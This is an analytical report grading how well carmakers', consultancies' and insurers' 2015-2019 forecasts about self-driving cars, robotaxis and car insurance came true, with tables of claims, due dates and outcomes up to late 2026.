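Unlike Gartner, which predicted what other firms would build, carmakers and ride-hailing companies were predicting their own products. They had their own engineers, and budgets and test results that no outside analyst could see, but this didn't help them much. Thirteen of their statements from 2015 to 2019 contain 18 dated claims, of which 17 are definite enough to score. Of those, two came true on time, six came true late and nine have not come true. That is a hit rate of 12%, but it covers only promises that people noticed, while Gartner's covers complete lists of predictions.

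Engineers classify driving software on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, it drives itself in some conditions, such as on a motorway, but the driver must take over when the car signals. Within a limited area or set of conditions, a Level 4 car needs no human ready to take over. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere. A robotaxi is a paid ride service that uses Level 4 cars with no driver on board. Executives seldom used the scale in public. According to Emerj's *The Self-Driving Car Timeline*, which collected the promises of 11 carmakers in about 2019, most executives who said "self-driving" meant Level 3 or 4.

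### What the companies promised

In August 2016 Ford announced that a Level 4 car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal would be in commercial operation in 2021, carrying ride-hailing passengers inside a mapped area. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that the car would be available in high volumes and that Ford would sell it to private buyers later. Ford had decided to skip Level 3 because its engineers couldn't find a way to keep drivers alert while the car drove itself. According to Emerj, the engineers themselves dozed off during tests.

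A month later Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer, in *The Third Transportation Revolution*, predicted that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides across the United States within five years. He also expected private car ownership to "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. The title of the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong* (2016) suggests that the essay was partly an argument with Elon Musk. Musk thought owners would rent out their own cars, while Zimmer thought companies would run fleets.

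Musk gave the shortest timelines. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the wheel. In April 2019 he told investors that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

The other carmakers mostly chose 2020 or 2021. BMW, working with Intel and the camera maker Mobileye, wanted "highly and fully automated driving" in series production by 2021. Volvo's Håkan Samuelsson hoped to offer self-driving on the motorway as a $10,000 option by the same year. Nissan's Carlos Ghosn gave 2020 for an autonomous car that could handle city streets and "probably 2025 for the driverless car". Toyota aimed to sell an automated motorway system in 2020. General Motors (GM) told investors in 2017 that it would launch a driverless ride service in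 big cities in 2019.

Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, was more cautious. In 2016 he said nobody was close to Level 5, but that several companies would very likely have Level 4 cars working in specific areas within a decade.

The Chinese search company Baidu changed its target dates more than once. In June 2016, Wang Jing, one of its senior vice presidents, promised mass production in five years (Fortune, 2016). By September, Fortune was reporting a goal of a driverless vehicle by 2018 and mass production by 2020. In October 2017, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, went back to 2021 for fully autonomous cars and added a self-driving bus for 2018 (Fox Business, *Baidu Plans Fully Self-Driving Bus in China Next Year*). The 2021 cars were to be Level 4, according to Dou (2017) in *Baidu, BAIC Team Up to Mass Produce Level 4 Autonomous Cars*. China's industry minister, Miao Wei,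 expected large-scale commercial use to take eight to ten years. Li replied in March 2018 that it might take three to five (China Services Info, 2018).

### What became of the programmes

Ford invested $1 billion in the start-up Argo AI in 2017 and relied on it for the driving software. Ford's next chief executive, Jim Hackett, conceded in 2019 that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" and said the first cars would have limited uses because they would stay inside a mapped area. Ford had already stated that limit in 2016, so Hackett conceded less than it seemed. Argo carried members of the public only with a safety operator on board. Ford stopped funding Argo in October 2022 and wrote off $2.7 billion.

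GM bought Cruise for $581 million in 2016. In 2019 Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, postponed the San Francisco launch because the cars needed more testing. Paid driverless rides began there in June 2022, about two and a half years late. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service and, in December 2024, closed the business after spending more than $10 billion.

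Uber and Lyft both gave up building their own self-driving software. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo with a safety driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021, a few months before Zimmer's five years were up. Lyft gave more than 800 million rides in 2024, or about 2.3 million a day. Even if every Waymo ride in late 2026 were counted as a Lyft ride, driverless rides would equal only about 3% of that number. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership was also wrong, as most households in nearly every big US city outside New York still own a car.

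No established carmaker sold a car that drives itself unsupervised on ordinary roads by the date it gave. BMW began selling a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams in Germany in 2024, but it has no Level 4 car. Volvo never released its motorway system, and Nissan's assistance systems still need an attentive driver. Toyota came closest to keeping its promise, with a motorway system in April 2021, but that promise was the most modest of the group because the driver remained responsible.

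Baidu did better than the Western carmakers. It had built 100 self-driving buses by July 2018 and so met that date, but only because Li had promised to finish the bus, not to run a service. Caixin Global's *No Date Set for Baidu’s Plan to Put 100 Self-Driving Buses* (2018) noted that no Chinese city yet had rules for commercial operation. Baidu started paid rides with no staff on board in 2022 and had several hundred such cars in Wuhan by 2024. It therefore reached Level 4 mass production one to three years after its 2021 date, depending on how many cars count as mass production.

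The grades split fairly clearly by what each company was trying to build. Waymo, Cruise and Baidu, which worked on driverless fleets for particular cities, were one to three years late. Most companies that promised private buyers a self-driving car have still not delivered one. One exception to the carmakers' poor record is a prediction reported by Emerj, in which Fiat Chrysler's Sergio Marchionne thought self-driving cars could be on the road by 2021. Waymo's first driverless passengers rode in Chrysler minivans. The table omits his remark because he said only that this could happen.

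At an assumed confidence of 80%, the Brier score is 0.57, far worse than a coin's.

### The million trips a day

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. In March 2018, it and Jaguar announced that they would work together to put Waymo's software in Jaguar's electric I-PACE. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said that Waymo would open a ride service to the public later that year and that I-PACEs would join Waymo's driverless fleet from 2020. It also said that up to 20,000 of the cars would be built in the first two years of production, "serving a potential one million trips per day".

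Waymo opened a service near Phoenix in December 2018, but only to a few hundred people and usually with a staff member at the wheel. In the announcement, Waymo had used "fully self-driving" to describe cars "with no one in the front seat". A service that met that description began in October 2020, about two years late. The first driverless I-PACEs carried Waymo employees in San Francisco in March 2022, also about two years late.

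The figures for cars and trips were due around 2022. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day. That is an outcome ratio of 0.07 for trips, four years after the target date.

State data support a total of roughly that size. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, which leaves about 20,000 a day for the other states. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, scaled up from a figure for the San Francisco area in proportion to the number of cars. Even at 4 million rides a month, the ratio would be only 0.13.

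The shortfall has two parts, too few cars and too few trips per car. A million trips from 20,000 cars means 50 trips per car each day. The recall notices that Waymo filed in November 2026 cover 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That is about 16 trips per car:

$$\frac{4{,}488}{20{,}000} \times \frac{16}{50} \approx 0.22 \times 0.32 \approx 0.07$$

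Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) put the fleet at just over 1,500 robotaxis and said that Jaguar had made its final delivery, from which Waymo would build a little over 2,000 more. That makes a total of about 3,500 Jaguars, less than a fifth of the 20,000. Jaguar has since stopped making the model, so it will not supply the rest.

Fifty trips a day, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, was also far more than a taxi normally makes. New York's yellow cabs averaged about 36 trips a day in 2014. Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, and its cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles. At those rates, 50 rides would take about 410 miles of driving. The original I-PACE had an official US range of 234 miles, so each car would have needed almost two full charges a day. Waymo may have assumed shorter trips or less empty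 driving in 2018, but the million looks like an upper limit that nobody had worked into an operating plan.

The announcement is graded "too vague to score" because it contains the words "up to" and "potential". The same rule kept Haldane's 15 million jobs out of the count. Treating the announcement as a plain promise would make it a miss and lower the hit rate from 12% to 11%.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo is again aiming for 20,000 vehicles, now by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require about 3,500 more cars in December. Waymo's weekly rides doubled from 250,000 to 500,000 in the 18 months to November 2026. If they kept doubling at that pace, they would reach a million a day in about 2032, ten years later than the original target.

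### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead in the United States. It served 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Most of its cars are still Jaguars, but about 300 of a cheaper new model, the Ojai, were in service by August (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*). The fleet has recently grown faster than the number of rides. Rides per car fell from about 24 a day in May 2025 to about 16 now. In California, miles driven rose 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of rides fell 3%.

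Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 incidents, without any collisions or injuries, and one car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It has since recalled its whole fleet because cars entered closed lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reports that one of these two faults has no permanent fix yet.

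Tesla began rides in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the car, and opened rides without one to the public in January 2026. Musk had planned for 500 cars by the end of 2025. In June 2026 Tesla had 42 cars registered in Texas, only about 20 of which ran unsupervised, and Waymo had 577, according to 刘 (2026) in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, an article in China's *National Business Daily*. In *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, Lambert (2026) found eight active cars in Austin in one September week. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reported 34 in Houston a month later.

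Miles driven are a steadier way to compare Tesla with Waymo. Tesla had passed one million unsupervised miles by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Waymo had driven more than 270 million by the end of June. Tesla's robotaxi service is growing quickly, but its fleet is far short of the million cars that Musk promised for 2020.

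Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and then in San Francisco. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so it is the closest on the road to the one Ford described in 2016. In January 2026 Brooks ranked Zoox a very distant second to Waymo and thought Tesla was not operating a real service. His view of Tesla now looks too harsh, because Tesla has since removed its safety monitors.

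In China, Baidu reached about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by late 2025, about as many as Waymo was giving that spring. Its rival Pony.ai had about 1,000 cars at the end of 2025 and aimed to have 3,000 by the end of 2026. Miao Wei's 2018 estimate of eight to ten years, meaning 2026 to 2028, now looks better than Li's three to five years.

### How "self-driving" changed its meaning

Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" originally meant a family car that took its owner anywhere without a driver. Today it usually means a driverless taxi service in certain cities. The company has to map and test each area first, and can withdraw the cars from roads they handle badly, as Waymo did with freeways. A private buyer would not accept the manufacturer barring their car from freeways.

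Waymo thinks it was a mistake to start with private cars. In Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026), the company calls the plan to improve driver assistance until it becomes full self-driving a "false summit". Ford made much the same argument in 2016, so it had chosen the right design five years before its car was due, but it still failed to build the car. Even Tesla has moved towards the fleet model. According to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026), it now intends to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones and only if those cars join its fleet.

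The taxis also depend on workers passengers don't see. In uncertain situations, a Waymo car sends a request to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and tells it what to do. California's data show 161,824 stops for this help in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the work grows with the fleet. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests from so many junctions that its staff couldn't keep up. Stationary cars blocked busy crossings, and Waymo paused the service. It also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

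Brooks has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but rely on hidden human help. Remote advice doesn't count against a company in the table below, because Level 4 rules out a human who stands ready to take over the driving, and a remote worker who answers a question is not doing that.

The hit rate stays low under two other definitions of a driverless car. If remote help disqualified a car, the Level 4 claims from Toyota's Pratt, Cruise, Baidu and Waymo would all become misses, leaving Baidu's bus as the only hit, 1 in 17 (6%). A looser definition would count any company's mapped taxi service as "the driverless car". Both of Ghosn's dates would then be hits, because Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, and the hit rate would rise to 4 in 17 (24%). But Ghosn was talking about the models Nissan would sell to consumers, so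 his claims count as misses in the table.

Musk's forecast of a coast-to-coast drive was easier to meet because it was worded as a forecast of capability. In the winter of 2025–26, Tesla enthusiasts reported crossing the country without touching the controls, while a person watched from the driver's seat. The forecast's grade is "met late", eight years after the date Musk gave.

### Were the dates only targets?

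Defenders of these executives say that the dates were meant as targets rather than forecasts. A deadline gives engineers and suppliers something to plan around, and a company that always meets its deadlines may be setting easy ones. Some of the wording supports this, as Samuelsson spoke of "our ambition" and Ford called 2021 an ambitious goal. Musk has since said that he has an even chance of meeting his dates.

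If the companies had an even chance of meeting each date, their products should have arrived early about as often as late. Of the delivered products in the table, only the Level 4 services for which Pratt allowed a full decade arrived more than a few months early. Ford also put "will have" in the headline of its announcement. The executives could easily have told the public that a date was a target by giving a likely range beside it, as Miao did.

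The companies spent money as if they believed the dates. Besides buying Cruise, GM paid $500 million for a stake in Lyft. Toyota committed $1 billion to its research institute, and Volvo and Uber started a $300 million joint project. Ford and Baidu each put $75 million into Velodyne, which makes laser sensors, and Ford doubled its Silicon Valley staff. This spending is good evidence that the executives were sincere, but that weakens the defence, because it means the dates guided real decisions. GM and Ford lost more than $12 billion between them on Cruise and Argo. Not all investors were convinced, and Ford's shares fell by nine cents on the day of its announcement.

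People outside the companies couldn't see the internal odds, and they planned around the public dates too. In November 2017 the British government said it wanted fully self-driving cars on the country's roads by 2021. That year the US House of Representatives passed a bill to let carmakers sell up to 100,000 cars a year without standard controls, but the Senate never passed it. In several US cities, including Nashville, opponents of new public transport argued that driverless cars would soon make trains and buses obsolete. Nashville's voters rejected a $5.4 billion transit plan in May 2018. Many voters objected to the cost, so the argument may not have decided the vote. Waymo arrived in the city eight years later and had just over 100 cars there by September 2026.

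| Source | Date made | Claim | Date due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 2015 | Automated motorway system on sale | 2020 | On sale in Japan in April 2021; slip 1 year | Met late |
| Tesla (Musk) | 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Customers' cars still need supervision; slip 9 years so far | Missed |
| BMW | 2016 | Highly and fully automated driving in series production | 2021 | Level 3 in 2024, no Level 4; slip 5 years so far | Missed |
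| Ford | 2016 | High-volume Level 4 cars without steering wheels in ride services | 2021 | Argo closed in 2022; slip 5 years so far | Missed |
| Lyft (Zimmer) | 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless | 2021 | All Waymo rides equal about 3% of Lyft's; slip 5 years so far | Missed |
| Lyft (Zimmer) | 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Most households in nearly all of them own a car; slip 1 year so far | Missed |
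| Nissan (Ghosn) | 2016 | Autonomous car for city streets | 2020 | Drivers must still pay attention; slip 6 years so far | Missed |
| Nissan (Ghosn) | 2016 | Driverless car | 2025 | None on sale; slip 1 year so far | Missed |
| Tesla (Musk) | 2016 | Coast-to-coast drive without touching the wheel | 2017 | Owners reported it in winter 2025–26; slip 8 years | Met late |
| Toyota (Pratt) | 2016 | Several companies have Level 4 cars in specific areas | 2026 | Waymo, Baidu, Zoox and others | Met |
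| Volvo (Samuelsson) | 2016 | Car that drives itself on the motorway | 2021 | Never released; slip 5 years so far | Missed |
| Baidu (Li) | 2017 | Self-driving bus completed | 2018 | 100 built by July 2018 | Met |
| Baidu (Li) | 2017 | Level 4 cars in mass production | 2021 | Driverless rides from 2022, hundreds of cars by 2024; slip 1–3 years | Met late |
| GM (Cruise) | 2017 | Driverless ride service in big cities | 2019 | San Francisco, June 2022; slip about 2.5 years; closed in 2024 | Met late |
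| Waymo | 2018 | Self-driving ride service open to the public | 2018 | Driverless from October 2020; slip about 2 years | Met late |
| Waymo and Jaguar | 2018 | I-PACEs join the driverless fleet | 2020 | March 2022; slip about 2 years | Met late |
| Waymo and Jaguar | 2018 | Up to 20,000 I-PACEs and a potential million trips a day | 2022 | About 3,500 I-PACEs; 71,000 trips a day in late 2026 | Too vague to score |
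| Tesla (Musk) | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | 42 registered in Texas in June 2026; slip 6 years so far | Missed |

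## Market and insurance forecasts for self-driving cars

The firms in this section forecast how many self-driving cars people would buy, how far those cars would drive and what would happen to car insurance. Several of them took their timing from the carmakers. Albright, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *Marketplace of change*, a paper for the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, listed the launch plans that car and technology companies had announced. They also cited Ford's chief executive, who expected fully autonomous cars to be on the market within five years. Forecasts that rely on the companies' own plans aren't independent evidence of when the cars would arrive.

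Of the 20 claims in this section that are definite enough to score, seven (35%) came true on time, a better rate than the carmakers' 12%. But three of the seven were about driver assistance, and the other four were predictions that little would change soon. No forecast that driverless cars would be in use on a given scale by a given year came true on time.

### Ten million cars by 2020

The most repeated forecast, from the news site Business Insider, was 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Headlines such as The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* spread it, and World Economic Forum (2017) repeated it without saying what counted as self-driving. Georgetown Watch's *10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020* (2016) reprints Business Insider's definition, which covers any car that can accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or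 no driver interaction". This includes Level 2 cars, whose drivers have to watch the road.

On that published definition, the forecast came true easily. By 2020 large carmakers such as Toyota and Honda were fitting lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control as standard on many models, and well over 10 million such cars were in use. Only a few hundred cars could drive passengers with nobody at the wheel. The table therefore marks the forecast as "met", although most people who saw the headline would have imagined something else. Business Insider also expected that cars able to handle every road situation without a driver would appear in 2019, but none exists yet.

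Business Insider's *Self-Driving Cars Will Really Take Off In 5 Years* had earlier charted a much lower estimate by the research firm Frost & Sullivan, that about 180,000 self-driving cars would ship by 2020. This was hundreds of times too high for driverless cars and at least 50 times too low for cars with driver assistance. Frost & Sullivan also told readers they were likely to commute in autonomous cars by 2025, but hardly anyone did.

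The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast driver assistance better than full autonomy. *Self-Driving-Vehicle Features Could Represent a $42 Billion Market by 2025* (2015) expected large numbers of partially self-driving cars by 2017, an "urban autopilot" by 2022 and fully autonomous driving by 2025. The first two forecasts came true if supervised systems count, as BCG's own examples of partial self-driving suggest they do. Several carmakers sold motorway systems by 2017, and Tesla opened its supervised city-driving software to all its North American buyers in November 2022. The third forecast was wrong, because BCG had asked drivers whether they would buy a fully self-driving car within about ten years, and they still couldn't buy one in 2025.

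BCG's forecast of a $42 billion market is too vague to score, because it assumed that carmakers would solve the problems of cyberattacks, liability, public resistance and mapping, and because market researchers disagree about which features to count. BCG also forecast, according to Autocar Professional, that 12.9% of the cars built in 2025 would be autonomous to some degree. The real share was at least twice that if Level 2 counts as autonomous, and close to zero if it doesn't.

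### Launch year, curve and price

These forecasts typically start with the year the cars go on sale, add a curve for how fast people switch, and use a price to justify the curve. The most extreme came from Arbib and Seba (2017) at their think tank RethinkX. *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* forecast that fleets of driverless electric cars would provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030, and that the number of vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million to 44 million.

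Arbib and Seba assumed that regulators would widely approve driverless cars in 2021. Rides would then cost a quarter to a tenth as much per mile as a new car, so people would switch, first in cities. Once the service had 10 to 20% of the market, more customers would bring more cars and shorter waits, which would bring more customers. Meanwhile, petrol stations would close and car owners' insurance bills would rise. Adoption would follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off at 95% ten years after approval. Growth would stop there because a fifth to a quarter of rural people would not switch.

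A simplified version of such a curve shows how much depends on the first year. Let *t* be the number of years since launch, and suppose the service reaches half of its final share after five years:

$$\text{share} = \frac{95\%}{1 + e^{-(t-5)}}$$

| Launch year | Share of miles in 2025 | Share of miles in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 26% | 93% |
| 2026 | 0.2% | 26% |

With the same technology, price and customers, a five-year delay cuts the 2030 figure by almost three quarters and the 2025 figure by more than 99%. The error is largest where the curve is steep, and most of the forecasters' target years fell there.

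IHS Automotive, which sells data to the car industry, forecast worldwide sales of nearly 600,000 autonomous cars in 2025 and 21 million in 2035, according to Fortune (2016). That is growth of 43% a year for ten years. If sales instead reach 600,000 in 2030 and grow at the same rate, sales in 2035 will be 600,000 × 1.43⁵, or about 3.6 million, a sixth of the forecast.

IHS had instead raised its forecast. In 2014 it predicted sales of about 230,000 self-driving cars in 2025 and 11.8 million in 2035, according to Gardner Business Media. Two years later it had nearly doubled the 2035 figure, citing a surge in the technology (*Analysts Boost Forecast for Autonomous Vehicle Sales*). Robotaxi companies added only a few thousand cars worldwide in 2025, so both IHS forecasts for that year were far too high, though the older one was closer. IHS also expected US deployment to begin with several thousand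 vehicles in 2020. Waymo reached that scale in 2025 or 2026, five or six years late, about the same delay as in the example above.

Assumptions about price can shift the forecast dates just as much. In a 2015 study, BCG expected self-driving equipment to cost $2,000 to $10,000 per car at launch and to get 4 to 10% cheaper each year. About 20% of the drivers it surveyed said they would pay more than $5,000. A $10,000 system would take under seven years to fall to $5,000 at 10% a year and 17 years at 4%, so the slower rate would delay the mass market by about a decade.

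### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

RethinkX's 95% forecast is not yet due, but driverless travel would have to grow much faster to meet it. Waymo provides nearly all US driverless rides. Its half a million rides a week, at about 4.25 miles each, add up to about 110 million miles a year. Even with two passengers on every ride, that is less than 0.006% of the 4 trillion passenger miles that Arbib and Seba started from. Reaching 95% by the end of 2030 would take about 14 doublings, or one every three and a half months, while Waymo's last doubling took 18 months.

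Arbib and Seba also expected 26 million cars to provide 5.7 trillion passenger miles a year, or about 600 per car per day. A Waymo car averages about 136, again assuming two passengers per ride. Arbib and Seba's figures for 2030 imply a cost of under 7 cents per passenger mile ($393 billion divided by 6 trillion miles). In 2025 the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, more than a similar trip with Uber or Lyft.

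RethinkX forecast 95% within ten years of regulatory approval, so the deadline depends on when regulators act. But Arbib and Seba also named 2030 and called the disruption inevitable. They described their 2021 approval date as a "key variable" that might turn out to be 2019 or 2020, and did not work through a later date. They also expected world oil demand to peak by 2020 at 100 million barrels a day, but in 2025 it was about 104 million.

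BCG's second study is better than its first, which makes its errors more useful. In *The Reimagined Car*, Collie, Rose and colleagues (2017) forecast that shared driverless electric cars would account for nearly 25% of US car passenger miles by 2030. They first estimated that a ride would cost 55 to 70 cents a mile in the largest cities, compared with $1.22 for a private car driven 10,000 miles a year. They then surveyed more than 6,000 people and excluded everyone with any obstacle, such as a need for child seats, which left 45% of the population. Finally, they calculated that a fleet owner would make the most profit by serving about 80% of that demand at peak times in cities of over 3 million people, about 50% in cities of 1 to 3 million, and none in small towns.

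Collie and colleagues underestimated how quickly the prices of parts would fall. They expected laser sensors to fall from $8,000 per vehicle to $200 by 2030 and batteries from $203 to $97 per kilowatt-hour. A Chinese manufacturer was offering sensors at under $200 by 2025, and average battery prices for electric cars reached about $97 in 2024. Their assumptions about operations were too optimistic. They assumed that a car would carry passengers for 80,000 of its 100,000 miles a year, but Waymo's Californian cars drive almost half their miles empty. They also expected wide deployment in the biggest US cities by 2025, but New York and Chicago had no robotaxi service that year. Reaching the 25% target would now take about 12 doublings in four years.

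McKinsey's *Automotive revolution* (2016) forecast that "up to 15 percent" of new cars could be fully autonomous in 2030, but only in a "progressive" scenario and once companies and regulators had resolved the outstanding problems. The forecast is usually quoted as simply 15%. It is too vague to score, as is the claim in Bloomberg New Energy Finance's *Some cities could see fuel consumption from light-duty vehicles fall by 75%*, about a joint study with McKinsey, that 40% of the cars in certain places could be autonomous by 2030. McKinsey also wrote, correctly, that fully autonomous vehicles were unlikely to be commercially available before 2020. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020.

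Some forecasts are for 2035 or later. A column in Fortune (2017) estimated that 95% of new vehicles sold in 2040 would be fully autonomous. PropertyCasualty360 (2017) reported that the Stevens Institute of Technology, a university in New Jersey, expected "as many as" 23 million such vehicles on US highways by 2035, a forecast that is impossible to grade because of the words "as many as".

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research organisation, was the best-known sceptic. In mid-2010s editions of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, he expected self-driving cars to make up 2 to 5% of new sales in the 2020s and most new sales only in the 2050s. He reasoned that earlier car technologies, such as automatic transmissions, had taken decades to spread, and that cars last a long time. Even this forecast looks too fast so far. Two per cent of US sales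 would be about 320,000 cars a year, while US robotaxi companies have been adding a few thousand a year.

### What insurers and their advisers expected

Safer cars should mean fewer claims and so lower premiums. In March 2016, the digital map company HERE and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, released a white paper, *The future of motor insurance*. It forecast that premiums in the 14 largest car markets would grow from $510 billion in 2015 to $594 billion in 2020, before inflation, compared with $616 billion without the new technology.

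Just Auto reported that the technology "could wipe USD20bn off insurance premiums". That figure is the gap between the two scenarios, and premiums were still forecast to rise by $84 billion. HERE and Swiss Re expected driver assistance to prevent only 4.3% of accidents by 2020. Lane-keeping, emergency braking and similar features would cut accidents by about a quarter if every car had them and every driver used them, but few cars would have them by then.

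Premiums in those countries were around $600 billion in 2020, or perhaps $550 billion at 2015 prices, based on a rough sum of national figures. The total is within a tenth of the forecast, so the grade is "met". It wasn't a hard test, since a forecast of no growth would also have fallen within the 0.8 to 1.25 range. The $22 billion saving can't be checked, because nobody can observe what the market would have been without the technology.

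KPMG's figures were more dramatic. Albright and colleagues estimated that US accidents per vehicle would fall by 80% by 2040, while the average accident would cost $35,000 instead of $14,000 because the damaged cars would contain more electronics. Together these changes would halve the loss per vehicle, but because there would be more vehicles, total losses would fall by about 40%, from $145 billion to $85 billion. Fleets and manufacturers would also pay a larger share, so losses covered by personal car insurance would fall from $125 billion to under $50 billion. A year later, KPMG's *The “Chaotic Middle”* (2016) raised the predicted fall in accidents to 85%.

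The 40% forecast is worded as something that "could" happen, so it is too vague to score, but it was based on a definite timetable in which all new vehicles would have autonomous capabilities in 2025. Only a few models could drive themselves that year, mostly in slow motorway traffic. US insurers' losses on personal cars have risen instead. They were well over $200 billion in 2024, higher than in 2013 even after inflation.

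The consultancy Accenture and Stevens Institute of Technology looked for new premiums to replace the old ones. *Autonomous Vehicles Will Add US$81 Billion in New Premiums for Auto Insurers* forecast that by 2025 insurers would collect a total of $64 billion for cybersecurity cover, $14 billion for faulty software and hardware, and $3 billion for public infrastructure. US insurers took in roughly $50 billion for cyber insurance from businesses of every kind between 2020 and 2025, and self-driving cars can have contributed only a small part of that.

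Intelligent Insurer's *$81bn new biz from autonomous vehicles to offset motor premium decline* reports that Accenture also expected autonomous vehicles to start lowering ordinary car premiums by 2026. The reduction could reach $25 billion, or 12.5% of the US market, by 2035. Some US insurers have cut prices since 2025, after two years of steep increases, but robotaxis can't be the reason, because there are only a few thousand of them among nearly 300 million vehicles.

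### Why premiums rose

Accenture's percentages imply a US market of about $200 billion, roughly the size of the personal car insurance market when Accenture made the forecast. By 2024 Americans were paying about $340 billion, after prices rose 20% in 2023. In Britain the average comprehensive policy cost £434 in 2022 and £622 in 2024, before prices eased in 2025.

Over the same years, driver assistance spread to most new cars, but the average cost of an insurance claim grew much faster than the number of claims fell. The average US collision claim rose from a little over $3,000 in the mid-2010s to about $6,000 in 2022. If each claim costs 75% more, the number of claims has to fall by 43% for an insurer's cost per car to stay the same.

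Crashes have not fallen as forecast. US police recorded about 6.3 million in 2015 and 6.1 million in 2023. A research institute funded by insurers told KPMG in 2015 that cars with front-crash prevention had 7 to 15% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. That reduction applies only to cars with the system, and the average American car is more than 12 years old. Claims dropped when people drove less in 2020 and stayed below their 2019 level afterwards, partly because fewer people commuted.

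Safety equipment explains part of the higher repair bill. A bumper may now contain radar, and a new windscreen often means recalibrating the camera behind it. Most of the rise, though, came from scarce and expensive used cars and parts in 2021 and 2022, higher wages for mechanics, and costlier injury claims in America. The link between accidents and premiums can be weak. In Britain, reported road casualties fell by about 31% between 2015 and 2024, but drivers still paid more for insurance.

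KPMG correctly modeled accidents as becoming less frequent but more expensive. It expected total accident costs to fall, but so far they have risen.

### Were insurers more careful than consultants?

KPMG's *Automobile insurance in the era of autonomous vehicles* (2015) surveyed US insurance executives whose companies collected almost $85 billion in car premiums. Of these executives, 97% expected little or no impact from driverless vehicles within five years, and 58% expected little in years six to ten. Both forecasts were right. Albright and colleagues thought the executives too sceptical, and wrote that they had held a similar view until they studied the subject.

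The sample was small (the percentages fit about 31 people), and some executives may have been sceptical because they hadn't thought about it, since a third of the firms had done nothing to prepare and 68% had budgeted nothing. The executives also did badly on price. In the same survey, 71% expected the premium per policy to fall, though they gave no date.

Still, all three scorable insurance-industry forecasts came true, two from this survey and one from HERE and Swiss Re, compared with 4 of 17 from consultancies, research firms and the press. I think incentives explain some of the gap. An insurer that cuts prices because it expects safer cars loses money the next year if the accidents continue. It can also wait, since most car policies last a year or less and it can reprice when claims fall. A consultancy earns nothing from a client who decides to wait, and KPMG's paper ends with a call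 to action. But the insurers were all predicting, in effect, that not much would happen, and people in an established industry tend to predict that whether or not it is true.

Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns the car insurer Geico, told shareholders in 2017 that driverless cars would become widespread only if they were safer, and that Geico's premiums would then fall. He thought this was a long way off. He gave no date, so his forecast is not in the table.

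| Source | Date made | Claim | Date due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHS | 2014 | About 230,000 autonomous cars sold in the year | 2025 | A few thousand | Missed |
| Frost & Sullivan | 2014 | About 180,000 self-driving cars shipped | 2020 | Hundreds driverless; over 10 million with driver assistance | Missed |
| Frost & Sullivan | 2014 | Readers likely to commute in autonomous cars | 2025 | Hardly anyone did | Missed |
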